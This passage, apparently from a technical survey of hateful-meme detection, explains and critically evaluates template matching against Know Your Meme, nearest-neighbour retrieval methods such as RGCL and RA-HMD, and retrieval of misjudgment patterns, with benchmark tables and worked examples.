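Know Your Meme is a user-written online encyclopedia of memes. A typical entry shows the original image and explains its meaning and origin, with examples of its use. The community reviews new entries before confirming them and can update them as usage changes.

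Bates and colleagues turned part of the site into a database, the Know Your Meme Knowledge Base. It contains 5,220 templates and 49,531 examples, about nine per template, along with the text of each entry. To comply with the site's terms of use, the researchers collected the pages from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive is incomplete, so they obtained only 5,220 of roughly 8,400 confirmed entries.

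The "about" section of each template's entry describes its meaning in ordinary prose. A person who reads the entry for *Is This a Pigeon?* will understand that the man is mistaken. Software has to extract that from the prose and then work out which label in a new meme is on the man.

### Matching near-copies with perceptual hashes

The oldest way to match memes to templates is to look for near-identical pictures. In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) used a five-step version of this method to track memes across Twitter, Reddit, the social network Gab and the Politically Incorrect board of the forum 4chan.

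1. Compute a *perceptual hash* of every image, a string of 64 zeros and ones that summarises its broad visual pattern. Pictures that look alike get similar hashes.
2. Compare two hashes by counting the positions where they differ. This count is the *Hamming distance*.
3. Group the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters wherever enough images lie close together, here within a distance of 8. Images in sparse areas stay outside every cluster.
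4. Choose the image that best represents each cluster, meaning the one with the smallest average squared distance from the rest.
5. Compare that image with the pictures on Know Your Meme, and accept an entry if the distance is 8 or less. If several entries match, choose the one with the largest share of matching pictures.

Zannettou and colleagues give the hashes of three images from a cluster of variants of a smug cartoon frog in a Nazi officer's cap. The first two hashes differ in 6 of the 64 positions. The third differs from each of the others in 12, which is above the limit of 8. It can still belong to the cluster because DBSCAN links images through intermediate ones.

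The researchers clustered about 5.8 million images from the 4chan board, Gab and a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Between 63 and 69 percent of each community's images did not fit any cluster, and only 13 to 24 percent of the clusters matched an entry on Know Your Meme. Three of the researchers checked 200 matched clusters and judged 89 percent of the matches correct. The method therefore made few false matches but left most images without an explanation. Many of those images were personal photographs, screenshots or other pictures unrelated to memes, so they did not need one.

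### Finding the nearest template

Perceptual hashes work poorly when somebody redraws a template or pastes its main character into another scene. Bates and colleagues therefore compare CLIP embeddings, which represent the content of an image as well as its layout. They embed the new meme and every template in the database, then choose the template whose embedding is closest to the meme's.

Every image has a nearest template, even a holiday photograph, so the detector needs a rule for deciding that a meme has no known template. One rule is to reject the match if the new meme is farther from the nearest template than that template's most distant example in the database.

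The table below applies the rule to four memes with invented distances. *Distracted Boyfriend*, the nearest template in the last two rows, is a stock photograph of a man turning to look at another woman in front of his girlfriend.

| New meme | Nearest template | Distance to template | Template's most distant example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pigeon still with new labels | *Is This a Pigeon?* | 0.42 | 0.55 | Match, correctly |
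| A rough drawing of the same scene | *Is This a Pigeon?* | 0.61 | 0.55 | No known template, wrongly |
| A snapshot of three friends in a street | *Distracted Boyfriend* | 0.58 | 0.70 | Match, wrongly |
| A photograph of an empty car park | *Distracted Boyfriend* | 0.94 | 0.70 | No known template, correctly |

A stricter rule could use the median example instead of the most distant one. If the median for *Distracted Boyfriend* were 0.40, the detector would correctly reject the snapshot. But if the median for *Is This a Pigeon?* were 0.35, it would also reject the first meme, an ordinary use of the template.

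The choice of rule greatly affects how many memes are matched to a template. When Bates and colleagues applied the most lenient rule to the training memes in MAMI, a collection of misogynous memes, only 136 were left without a template. The strictest rule, which rejects any meme farther from a template than the closest quarter of that template's examples, left 2,789 without one. They say that most MAMI memes don't use a template, so the lenient rule must have accepted many false matches.

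They also inspected 500 of the closest matches between their database and FigMemes, a collection of 5,141 memes from the same 4chan board. In 39.2 percent of cases the meme was the template itself, sometimes cropped or distorted, and in 15.2 percent it was a customised version. Another 28.8 percent were related to the template but looked different, and 16.8 percent matched an image that was not based on a template. Typical matches would be worse, since these were the closest ones.

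### Predicting labels by counting templates

Bates and colleagues tested how well a meme's template predicts its label, using a deliberately crude method called Template-Label Counter. It matches each training meme to its nearest template and records the meme's label. If most training memes matched to a template are offensive, the method labels every later meme with that template offensive. If a template never occurred in training, the method assigns the most common label in the training data. Some versions also compare the words in the meme with the template's "about" section, or take a vote among several nearby templates.

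The tests used four collections: MAMI; FigMemes, which is labelled for figurative language such as irony and metaphor; MultiOff, which has 743 memes about the 2016 US presidential election; and Memotion 3, which has 10,000 memes in Hindi and English. None uses the Facebook definition of hate speech. The scores in the table are out of 100. Those for Memotion 3 and the types of misogyny are weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, and the rest are macro-F1.

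| Task | Always the most common label | Best earlier trained classifier | Counting, best version | Counting, version chosen on validation data | Counting, no shared templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiOff, offensive or not | 37.9 | 54.0 | 61.9 | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| Memotion 3, sentiment | 21.5 | 33.3 | 37.8 | 28.7 | 22.8 |
| Memotion 3, type of message | 72.6 | 74.7 | 80.5 | 79.1 | 70.9 |
| FigMemes, figurative language | 5.7 | 47.7 | 29.8 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
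| MAMI, misogynous or not | 33.3 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 43.2 | 29.5 |
| MAMI, type of misogyny | 18.2 | 73.1 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 18.1 |

The best version of the method beat the earlier classifiers on MultiOff and both Memotion 3 tasks, with no training beyond counting. Bates and colleagues conclude that templates are a strong signal earlier work had overlooked.

The MultiOff result of 61.9 is much less secure than it looks, because it is the highest score among 75 versions of the method that Bates and colleagues report. The lowest score was 38.7, and only four versions beat the earlier best of 54.0. When they chose a version by its score on separate validation memes, as a developer would have to, it scored 37.9, no better than labelling every meme harmless. The earlier classifiers on MultiOff were also weak compared with those that Bates and colleagues trained themselves using CLIP models, which scored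 around 60 to 65.

### Templates shared between training and test memes

Label counting can work only if the same templates occur in the training and test data. To test the method without that overlap, Bates and colleagues wrote TSplit, a program that splits a dataset so that all memes with the same template are on the same side. The last column of the table shows the results on this split when the method uses one nearest template. Every score falls to about the level of always choosing the most common label, because the test templates are absent from the training data and the method uses no other information.

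The method had therefore learned which labels each template tended to have in a particular collection. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not actually understand memes". A vote among four or five templates recovers some of the loss, with a score of 51.8 on MultiOff, but it uses the labels of memes that merely look similar. Retrieving labelled memes by similarity does this more directly.

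Classifiers with more training could be using the same shortcut. If a platform's test data contains the same popular templates as its training data, a detector may score well and then fail when a new template spreads. Scores from CLIP-based classifiers suggest that this danger is limited, at least on these datasets. After TSplit divided the data again to separate the templates, their scores on MultiOff fell from 63.6 to between 58.2 and 62.6, although they also had fewer memes to learn from. On the misogyny task, their scores rose from 71.8 to between 82.1 and 85.7. Separating the templates should not make a task easier, so the rise probably reflects the different memes in the new test set.

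TSplit also leaves some important overlap between the two sides of the split. Bates and colleagues looked through 1,000 of the re-divided FigMemes images and found characters such as Pepe the Frog on both sides, in different templates or in images with no template.

### Giving a model the template's explanation

Counting labels ignores most of what Know Your Meme offers, which is an explanation of what each template means. In a second experiment, Bates and colleagues gave that explanation to LLaVA, an early vision-language model, along with three labelled examples from the task. Without template information, LLaVA's best score on MultiOff was 49.0, which it reached when given only the words in the meme and no image. Adding the nearest template's name and "about" section, and discarding distant matches, raised this to 56.4. Discarding distant matches helped more than adding the explanation.

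However, these scores are micro-averaged F1, which is the same as accuracy when choosing between two labels. About 60 percent of MultiOff memes are not offensive, so a program that always answered "not offensive" would have scored higher than LLaVA did with the explanations.

The same additions raised LLaVA's score on the misogyny task from 47.7 to 56.8. Knowledge of templates is unlikely to explain this gain, since most MAMI memes have no template. The extra text may have affected how readily the model answered "misogynous", regardless of its content. As with the knowledge graphs, a test with mismatched explanations would help settle this.

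### Finding templates without a database

A detector that relies on Know Your Meme can match a meme only to templates the site contains. Bloem and Ilievski (2025), in *Clustering Internet Memes Through Template Matching and Multi-Dimensional Similarity*, instead find templates in the memes themselves. Their software first groups only the most similar images and treats each group as a template. It then adds the remaining memes to these groups one by one, starting with those closest to an existing group.

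The software compares memes in four ways:

- Form includes layout, colours and small visual details.
- Visual content covers the objects and scenes in the picture.
- Text is the wording of the caption.
- Identity means the face of a person or character.

Bloem and Ilievski tested the method on 20,786 memes from Know Your Meme and Reddit. For the Know Your Meme images, they measured how consistently each cluster contained images from a single entry. The average was 0.87 when 11,000 memes were clustered, compared with 0.54 for ordinary clustering with the same features. Twelve people also tried to pick the outsider from sets of five memes, four of which came from the same cluster. They succeeded 86.5 percent of the time with the new clusters and 49.1 percent with the ordinary ones, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

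The experiment also raises a problem with using CLIP to find templates. CLIP weighs the words printed on a picture heavily, so two memes can seem similar because of their captions. Clusters based on CLIP alone had a consistency of 0.51 with 5,000 memes, while a model trained only on images reached 0.71. Matching a meme to the wrong template because of its caption is a serious weakness, since the caption is the part that users change most often.

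One of Bloem and Ilievski's examples is a hateful template, a still from a Serbian nationalist propaganda video that far-right groups have spread online. Matching by form finds copies of the still with other pictures pasted over it. Matching by visual content finds a redrawn comic version, and matching by identity finds the soldier's face in unrelated scenes. A detector that relied on near-identical copies would miss the comic version and the unrelated scenes. But Bloem and Ilievski selected these examples from the best matches and did not measure how many hateful memes the method finds. Their clusters also have no explanations, so someone would still have to decide what each template means and whether it is harmful.

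The Internet Meme Knowledge Graph, which Tommasini, Ilievski and Wijesiriwardene published in 2023, instead adds more outside information. Bloem and Ilievski describe it as an extension of Know Your Meme with general world knowledge and millions of memes. The graph could connect the explanation of a template to facts about the people or films it refers to, which would combine the two kinds of lookup. Bates and colleagues point out that the graph contains no images and that its makers did not test it on a task such as detecting offensive memes. Its value for hate detection is therefore unproven. Bloem and Ilievski report that Joshi, Ilievski and Luceri have since matched new memes to its templates by comparing images.

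### A harmless template with a hateful caption

Most popular templates are harmless, but people can put a hateful caption on any of them. The template then supplies only part of the meme's meaning.

| Question | What the template supplies | What the added text or picture must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the target? | The position that plays the fool or the villain | The person or group in that position |
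| What is the attitude? | The usual tone, such as ridicule or dismay | Any sign that this meme reverses the tone |
| Is it hate speech? | Usually nothing | Whether the attack concerns a protected characteristic |

Template-Label Counter gives every meme with the same template the same label, so it cannot use the information in the last column. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts how people use templates. It also means the method could not tell a hateful meme from a benign confounder that keeps the picture and changes only the text.

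Changes to the picture cause similar problems. Zannettou and colleagues found a cluster of memes in which two frogs search for somebody hiding behind a counter in the kitchen scene from *Jurassic Park*. The hidden character varies, and in one version it is an antisemitic caricature. All the versions belong to the same cluster because most of the picture stays the same. A perceptual hash is useful for matching because it tolerates small changes, but here a small change makes the meme hateful.

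### Pepe the Frog and its offshoots

The meaning of a template can also change. Bates and colleagues explain that people first used Pepe the Frog much like an emoticon, to express a mood. By 2018 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, was treating Pepe as a hate symbol. The earlier uses continued, so you can't tell from a meme's date alone which meaning applies.

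Pepe has also split into many memes. Zannettou and colleagues found 525 clusters of frog images that belonged to 23 entries on Know Your Meme. Sad Frog expresses dismay, often ironically, while Apu Apustaja portrays a simple-minded character who speaks broken English. Smug Frog appears in ordinary jokes as well as in memes with Nazi uniforms and concentration camps. Matching a meme to its exact entry can therefore indicate its likely mood, but a match to Smug Frog doesn't show whether the meme is hateful.

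Different communities can use the same template in different ways. Sad Frog was the most common meme on the 4chan board and the third most common on Reddit, where people mostly shared harmless memes. If Template-Label Counter learned from 4chan, it might label most Sad Frog memes hateful, including Reddit memes that complain about homework.

Tags on Know Your Meme don't solve the problem either. Zannettou and colleagues counted a meme as racist if its entry had a tag such as "racism" or "antisemitism". This picked out 117 memes, but none of the frog entries among the most frequently posted memes. A detector that relied on these tags would treat a frog in a Nazi cap as harmless.

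Some images combine templates. Bates and colleagues found a picture that merged Angry Pepe with Mocking SpongeBob, a template that expresses contempt. They retrieved several nearby templates and used their combined explanations to interpret the image as angry derision by the far right. Because the two templates convey anger and contempt but not the poster's politics, this interpretation also relied on knowing that the picture came from a 4chan board with a reputation for extremism.

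### Images with no template

Many hateful memes use a photograph that has never been a template. Even if the software found an explanation of a meme format, it would not help with the Anne Frank meme.

A false match can do more damage than no match, because it gives the detector an explanation of a different joke. In one of Bloem and Ilievski's examples, the template is an elderly woman looking confused. Matching by visual content returned other elderly women who did not look confused. A detector that attached the template's explanation to those pictures would wrongly treat them as expressing confusion.

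Bates and colleagues had mixed results when they changed Template-Label Counter to reject distant matches. The new version assigned the most common training label to memes that seemed to have no template. The score rose from 43.2 to 52.9 on the misogyny task and from 37.9 to 52.8 on MultiOff. On Memotion 3, which contains many templates, the sentiment score fell from 28.7 to 18.9, probably because the new version rejected too many correct matches. Assigning the most common label is also a poor substitute for examining the meme, and a developer would have to set the distance threshold separately for each platform.

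### Missing, late and disputed entries

A community encyclopedia can describe a template only after somebody has noticed it and written an entry. Zannettou and colleagues collected 15,600 entries between October and December 2017, and by May 2018 the site had 18,300. A copy of the site therefore goes out of date within months. Bates and colleagues' database has a larger gap, lacking more than a third of the entries the community had already confirmed. If a new hateful format isn't in the database, the detector will either find no template or choose an older one that looks similar.

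The existing entries seem reasonably good. Three of the researchers who worked with Zannettou read 162 entries and considered only three (1.85 percent) bad or insufficient. They judged whether each entry was an adequate description, which is easier than judging whether it covers every hateful use of the template.

People can also disagree about what a template means, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. One group may use a format as a coded insult while everyone else treats it as a joke, and the template's entry may mention only the joke. Even if the entry describes both uses, the detector has to infer which one applies from the caption, the changes to the picture and, if the platform allows it, where the meme appeared.

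## Retrieving similar memes that have already been labelled

Many memes use no known template but resemble a meme that somebody has already labelled. A detector can keep labelled memes in a database, find the ones most similar to a new meme, and classify it by a vote over their labels. This is called *nearest-neighbour classification*. An entry to the 2021 shared task of the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) was an early use of it on hateful memes. Newer systems also train the embeddings they compare, so that a meme's neighbours are more likely to share its label.

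### A vote among five neighbours

Suppose a detector receives the Anne Frank meme and finds the five stored memes below, listed with invented *cosine similarities*. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

| Stored meme | Label | Similarity | Contribution to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same portrait with another joke about gas | Hateful | 0.91 | +0.91 |
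| A photograph of a concentration camp with a joke about cooking | Hateful | 0.88 | +0.88 |
| A cook beside a smoking oven, with a caption about a burnt dinner | Harmless | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| A schoolgirl at a desk, with a caption about homework | Harmless | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| A waxwork in a museum, with a caption about queues | Harmless | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A simple count gives the wrong answer, because three of the five memes are harmless. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, instead weight each vote by similarity:

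score = σ( Σ over the K neighbours, of label × similarity )

Here K is the number of neighbours, and the label is +1 for a hateful meme and −1 for a harmless one. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. In the example, the total is 0.22 and the score is 0.55, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 labels the meme hateful.

### Why a hateful meme lands next to its harmless copy

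The vote fails if the nearest memes have the wrong label, and benign confounders make this likely. The skunk meme and its harmless copy with roses have identical captions, so half of what their embeddings represent is the same. An ordinary image-text model learns to represent what a picture shows and what a caption is about. It isn't trained to place two memes far apart because one of them is an insult.

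Mei and colleagues demonstrate the problem with HateCLIPper, a detector that multiplies CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption element by element. They show three hateful memes, each with two harmless copies, one with a new picture and one with a new caption. The similarity between the hateful memes and their copies ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. HateCLIPper labelled all three hateful memes harmless, and gave one a probability of only 0.038 of being hateful.

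### Retrieval-guided contrastive learning

To fix this, Mei and colleagues propose RGCL, which retrains the embeddings to separate such memes. It uses *contrastive learning*, which trains a model to bring some pairs of items closer together and push others apart. RGCL chooses the pairs by retrieval.

The system leaves the CLIP part of HateCLIPper unchanged and trains a small network on top of it. For each training meme, called the anchor, it uses three kinds of example:

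- The nearest other meme with the same label, which the training should bring closer. Mei and colleagues call this the *pseudo-gold positive*.
- The nearest meme with the opposite label, which the training should push away. This *hard negative* is often a benign confounder of the anchor.
- All memes with the opposite label in the same training batch, a group of 64 memes that the system processes together. These are mostly unrelated to the anchor.

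The system computes all the embeddings again after each pass through the training data, because the nearest memes change as the network learns. The contrastive loss for one anchor is

loss = −log( e^sim(g, p) / ( e^sim(g, p) + Σ over n in N, of e^sim(g, n) ) )

In this formula, g is the embedding of the anchor, p is the embedding of its pseudo-gold positive, and N is the set of embeddings of the hard negative and the opposite-label memes in the batch. The function sim is cosine similarity, e is about 2.718, and log is the natural logarithm. Training lowers the loss by raising the similarity between g and p and reducing the similarity between g and every embedding in N.

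If an anchor has a similarity of 0.6 to its positive and 0.9 to a single negative, the fraction is 1.82 / (1.82 + 2.46), or 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and −0.7, the fraction rises to 0.83 and the loss falls to 0.18.

RGCL adds a second loss for an ordinary classifier that uses the same embeddings. This *cross-entropy* loss is −( y × log q + (1 − y) × log(1 − q) ), where y is 1 for a hateful meme and 0 for a harmless one, and q is the classifier's estimated probability that the meme is hateful. The finished system can therefore use either the classifier or the neighbours' vote.

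After this training, the similarities between the three hateful memes and their harmless copies ranged from −0.57 to −1.00, and the classifier labelled all nine memes correctly. Mei and colleagues chose these memes as examples. They also picked out 24 confounder memes from the validation data, on which accuracy rose from 66.7 to 83.3 percent, a difference of four memes.

On the full Hateful Memes test set, RGCL reached 78.8 percent accuracy, compared with 76.0 percent for HateCLIPper. Its AUROC, on a scale of 100, was 87.0, compared with 85.5 for HateCLIPper and 86.6 for Flamingo, a fine-tuned vision-language model with 80 billion parameters. RGCL trains only about 5 million parameters. The researchers identified the source of the gain by removing parts of the method one at a time.

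| Examples used in contrastive training | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| Without the pseudo-gold positive | 86.0 | 77.3 |
| Without the hard negative | 86.1 | 77.1 |
| Without either | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| No contrastive training | 85.5 | 76.0 |

When the pseudo-gold positive is missing, the system uses same-label memes from the batch. Searching for neighbours therefore accounts for two of the 2.8 points of accuracy, and contrastive training with memes in the batch accounts for the rest. Retrieving more neighbours made the results worse, with accuracy falling back to 76.0 percent at four hard negatives per anchor. Training didn't work at all without the opposite-label memes from the batch.

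This is good evidence that RGCL improves how a detector combines picture and text, but much weaker evidence that the detector gained background knowledge, because the training adds no facts and uses the same labels as before. Mei and colleagues examined the remaining errors and found that the system missed subtle facial expressions, which are visible in the picture.

### Changing the database without retraining

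An advantage of a vote over a trained classifier is that the detector can use a new labelled meme as soon as a moderator adds it to the database. To test this, Mei and colleagues trained a detector on HarMeme, the collection about COVID-19, and tested it on Hateful Memes. They then replaced the HarMeme database with the training memes from Hateful Memes, without changing the embedding model. All the results in the table use a vote among ten neighbours.

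| Training data | Database | HateCLIPper: AUROC / accuracy | With RGCL: AUROC / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | HarMeme | 55.8 / 51.9 | 60.0 / 57.2 |
| HarMeme | Hateful Memes | 54.4 / 50.3 | 66.6 / 59.9 |
| Hateful Memes | Hateful Memes | 84.6 / 73.3 | 86.7 / 78.3 |

For RGCL, the new database raised AUROC by 6.6 points, which closed about a quarter of the gap to a system trained on the right data. Accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, on a test where random guessing scores 50 percent. HateCLIPper without RGCL got slightly worse, because a better database doesn't help if the embeddings don't place relevant memes close together.

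The new database also contained 8,500 labelled memes, and labelling is most of the work of retraining. RGCL trains in about 30 minutes on a single graphics card. Changing the database is therefore most useful for reacting to a new meme on the day it appears, and a platform with thousands of new labels should probably retrain the model as well.

### RA-HMD and its two training stages

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to vision-language models in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*. They call their system RA-HMD and published the final version of the paper as *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025).

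The first stage fine-tunes the vision-language model with LoRA to write the word "benign" or "hateful". At the same time, it trains a small network that turns the model's last internal state into an embedding, and a classifier that uses this embedding. The second stage freezes the vision-language model and trains only the small network and the classifier, with a contrastive loss like RGCL's. This stage uses one pseudo-gold positive and one hard negative per anchor, because adding the other memes from the batch made the results slightly worse. The whole procedure takes about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

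A new meme can then get its label from the word the model writes, from the classifier, or from a weighted vote among the 20 nearest stored memes. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. "Ordinary" means the usual fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the label. In the columns for a different dataset, the model was trained on HarMeme for the Hateful Memes test and on Hateful Memes for the other five tests.

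| Test data | Ordinary, same dataset | RA-HMD classifier, same dataset | Ordinary, different dataset | RA-HMD vote, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 78.7 | 80.9 | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 79.1 | 88.2 | 48.5 | 81.9 |
| Harm-P (US politics) | 82.8 | 89.6 | 55.2 | 67.3 |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 73.9 | 79.7 | 61.1 | 74.5 |
| MultiOFF (2016 election) | 67.8 | 70.9 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
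| PrideMM (LGBTQ+ Pride) | 73.2 | 78.1 | 58.1 | 68.8 |

RA-HMD beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six within-dataset tests. Its best result on Hateful Memes, using the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, was 82.1 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 91.1. The earlier record, from a 55-billion-parameter model, was 80.8 percent and 89.2. The MultiOFF results are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the more common label would give 61 percent accuracy.

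The gains across datasets are much larger, but the comparison is uneven. The vote searches the labelled training memes of the dataset being tested (3,013 for HarMeme), while the ordinary model in the table is given none of them. Giving that model a few in the prompt raised its accuracy on HarMeme to only 52.8 percent. The rest of the 33-point gap could come from the much larger supply of labels as well as from better training.

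In another experiment, Mei and colleagues separated the two by keeping the trained weights of Qwen2-VL-7B fixed and changing only how the system reached its decision. The figures again show accuracy.

| Decision | Hateful Memes, trained on it | HarMeme, trained on it | Hateful Memes, trained on HarMeme | HarMeme, trained on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word written by the model | 81.9 | 88.0 | 64.3 | 60.3 |
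| Trained classifier | 82.1 | 88.1 | 55.4 | 52.2 |
| Vote among neighbours | 81.8 | 88.0 | 69.3 | 81.7 |

Using similar labelled memes when classifying a new one improved results only when the training and test data came from different datasets. The gain was far larger on HarMeme than on Hateful Memes.

The second stage of training contributed less than the database. In the transfer tests, the vote scored 66.7 percent on Hateful Memes and 78.7 percent on HarMeme without that stage, compared with 69.3 and 81.7 percent for the full procedure.

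### Background knowledge or a precedent

The database in these experiments stores an embedding and a label for each meme. It contains no statements about Anne Frank, so the vote in the five-neighbour example relies only on the fact that people labelled similar memes hateful.

Finding a relevant labelled meme still requires some background knowledge. A portrait of Anne Frank and a photograph of a concentration camp look nothing alike, so their embeddings will be close only if the model already associates her with the camps. If it doesn't, the nearest memes may be about kitchens. In that case the missing knowledge causes the same error as before, and adding more labelled memes won't help unless one of them uses the same portrait.

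Unlike an encyclopedia, labelled neighbours show how the people who built a dataset applied their labelling rule. For the Corona beer meme, a detector with a HarMeme database would probably find similar memes labelled harmful, even if it had no information about the virus. Replacing that database with one labelled by Facebook's definition could change the verdict, even if the detector's information about beer and disease stayed the same.

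The transfer results fit this account. Mei and colleagues also tried the vote with Qwen2-VL-7B before training it on any memes. On HarMeme, the vote was 72.4 percent accurate, compared with 64.1 percent when they asked the model directly for a label. On Hateful Memes, the vote scored 64.5 percent and the direct question 63.2 percent. HarMeme covers a narrow subject and has an unusual definition of harm, so labels on similar memes are informative. The confounders in Hateful Memes weaken the link between a meme's subject and its label. If neighbours mainly filled gaps in background knowledge, one would expect a benefit larger than 1.3 points on Hateful Memes, which includes jokes about history and stereotypes.

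The two collections differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't settle the question. A more direct test would show a vision-language model the retrieved memes without their labels. If they still helped, the model would be using their content, such as a caption that names the concentration camp. Otherwise, the benefit would depend on the labels.

### Putting labelled cases into a prompt

Showing a vision-language model the stored memes could let it learn from their content as well as their labels, but this worked poorly in the experiments with RA-HMD. With four labelled examples in the prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 63.8 percent on Hateful Memes and from 58.5 to 66.1 percent on MAMI, but LLaVA's fell from 59.6 to 38.9 percent on MultiOFF. Adding more examples did not reliably help, whereas voting on the neighbours' labels improved with up to about 20 neighbours.

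LoReHM uses labelled examples in a more elaborate way. A 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA acts as an agent that works from a few of them. Mei and colleagues list its accuracy at 65.6 percent on Hateful Memes, 73.7 on HarMeme and 75.4 on MAMI. RA-HMD with a much smaller LLaVA was 8.2 points better on HarMeme and slightly worse on the other two. GPT-4o scored 65.0, 67.2 and 62.9 without examples.

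The GPT-4o figures are a poor guide to what such a model can do. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.7 percent accuracy on MAMI with a later version of GPT-4o, also without examples. Mei and colleagues deliberately did not adapt their prompt to each dataset, reasoning that a platform may not know in advance what kind of hate it will face. The 20-point difference between the two results suggests that the wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of retrieval method.

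ExplainHM++ uses retrieved memes to inform a debate. *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced its predecessor, ExplainHM, in which models write one argument that a meme is harmful and another that it is harmless. A small fine-tuned language model then judges whether the meme is harmful, using both arguments and the meme itself. Mei and colleagues list ExplainHM's accuracy on the political memes in Harm-P as 90.7 percent, the best result before RA-HMD reached 91.6 percent with Qwen2-VL-7B.

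The debate depends on how well the models already understand the meme. If neither argument for the Anne Frank meme mentions the Holocaust, the judge has to choose between two accounts of a joke about cooking. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness in *ExplainHM++* and retrieve similar memes to strengthen and refine the arguments. They report better results than earlier methods on three public datasets. A retrieved meme could supply a missing reference, since the models can use its content, but higher accuracy doesn't show whether it did that or only made one verdict more likely.

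### Retrieving reasons for past mistakes

A search for similar content may not connect two memes that make the same kind of attack with different pictures and captions. Wang and colleagues therefore store a short explanation of why a model might misjudge each labelled meme. Their system, PatMD, retrieves these explanations, which they call *misjudgment risk patterns*.

1. GPT-4o describes each stored meme at four levels: the broad category, such as disability or religion; the people or symbols concerned; the technique, such as irony or a stereotype; and how the meme carries it out.
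2. GPT-4o then writes the pattern. For a harmful meme it explains how a model could overlook the harm, and for a harmless one it explains what could cause a false alarm.
3. For a new meme, the system finds candidates with similar pictures or text among both the harmful and the harmless memes.
4. It ranks the candidates and adds the patterns of the best two to the prompt. The detector's instructions tell it to analyse the meme independently before it considers them.

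The ranking score is 0.7 × image similarity + 0.3 × text similarity, plus 0.1 for each matching level. The system compares the levels from the top down and stops at the first mismatch. In one example, two memes use "vegetable" as an insult for disabled people but have little else in common. Their content similarity gives a score of 0.55, which four matching levels raise to 0.95.

That match also depends on an accurate four-level description of the new meme. If the model that writes the description takes "vegetable" literally, it will choose the wrong category, and the system may not find the pattern that explains the insult.

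Wang and colleagues tested PatMD with six vision-language models on 6,626 memes from GOAT-Bench, a collection that covers five tasks. Averaged over the tasks, macro-F1 rose from 69.4 to 74.7 out of 100 for GPT-4o and from 59.4 to 70.9 for the smaller InternVL3-14B. Most of the improvement came from detecting sarcasm, where macro-F1 rose by an average of 18.9 points across the six models. On hatefulness, it rose by an average of only 1.4 points, and two of the models got worse. Without the patterns, LLaVA scored 33.3 on sarcasm, which is what a program would get by giving every meme the same answer. The patterns may have helped LLaVA on sarcasm mainly by making it favour one answer less.

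An ablation with InternVL3-14B checked whether the patterns had to be relevant. The figures are macro-F1.

| Version | All five tasks | Hatefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No patterns | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Patterns retrieved at random | 66.9 | 69.8 |
| Full retrieval | 70.9 | 75.1 |

Across all tasks, random patterns gave nearly two thirds of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from general advice or from the new prompt. On hatefulness, relevant patterns mattered more, accounting for 5.2 points of the 6.8-point improvement. This is some of the better evidence that what a system retrieves can affect hate detection, although InternVL3-14B benefited more on this task than any other model.

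The patterns also helped with newer memes. Wang and colleagues tested them on 500 political memes posted on X between April and July 2025, without changing the database, and InternVL3-14B's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 72.6 percent. A pattern about irony or about comparing people with animals can apply to a politician who recently became famous, whereas a stored label is useful only if the new meme resembles an old one.

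Such patterns can contain background knowledge, such as an explanation of the "vegetable" insult. However, GPT-4o wrote them for every detector in the tests, so a smaller model could be benefiting from GPT-4o's knowledge. Other patterns only indicate that background is needed. For a meme that uses a panda to make a point about racism, one retrieved pattern mentions that irony can depend on social and political context. A model without that context still has to get it from another source.

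### Copies, wrong labels and missing neighbours

Test scores for a nearest-neighbour detector can be too high if the same meme occurs in both the training and the test data. Mei and colleagues search only the training memes, which keeps the test labels out of the database. But if people reposted a meme with a different crop or a corrected spelling, one version could be in the training data and another in the test data, and the detector would only have to copy the label. This is more likely in collections taken directly from social media, such as HarMeme. In Hateful Memes, a near-copy may be a benign confounder with the opposite label, so copying its label could equally cause an error. Researchers could look for near-copies with the perceptual hashes that Zannettou and colleagues used to group memes, and report the scores with and without those memes.

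A wrong label in the database can also change the result. If a moderator had marked the first meme in the five-neighbour example as harmless, the total would fall from 0.22 to −1.60 and the score from 0.55 to 0.17. A vote among 20 neighbours is less sensitive to one mistake, but if many copies of a popular meme have the same wrong label, they can outvote the other neighbours. Correcting the labels fixes the vote immediately but doesn't undo the errors' effect on the embeddings, because RGCL and RA-HMD use the same labels to decide which memes to bring together.

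When a meme is truly new, the database may contain nothing relevant, but a search for the nearest 20 will still return 20 memes. Weighting the votes by similarity offers limited protection because the formula adds them instead of averaging them. Twenty harmless memes with a similarity of only 0.2 each give a total of −4 and a score of 0.02, which looks like near certainty that the new meme is harmless. With a minimum similarity, like the distance limits used in template matching, the detector could send such a meme to a person or search for its references elsewhere.

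## Searching Wikipedia and the web

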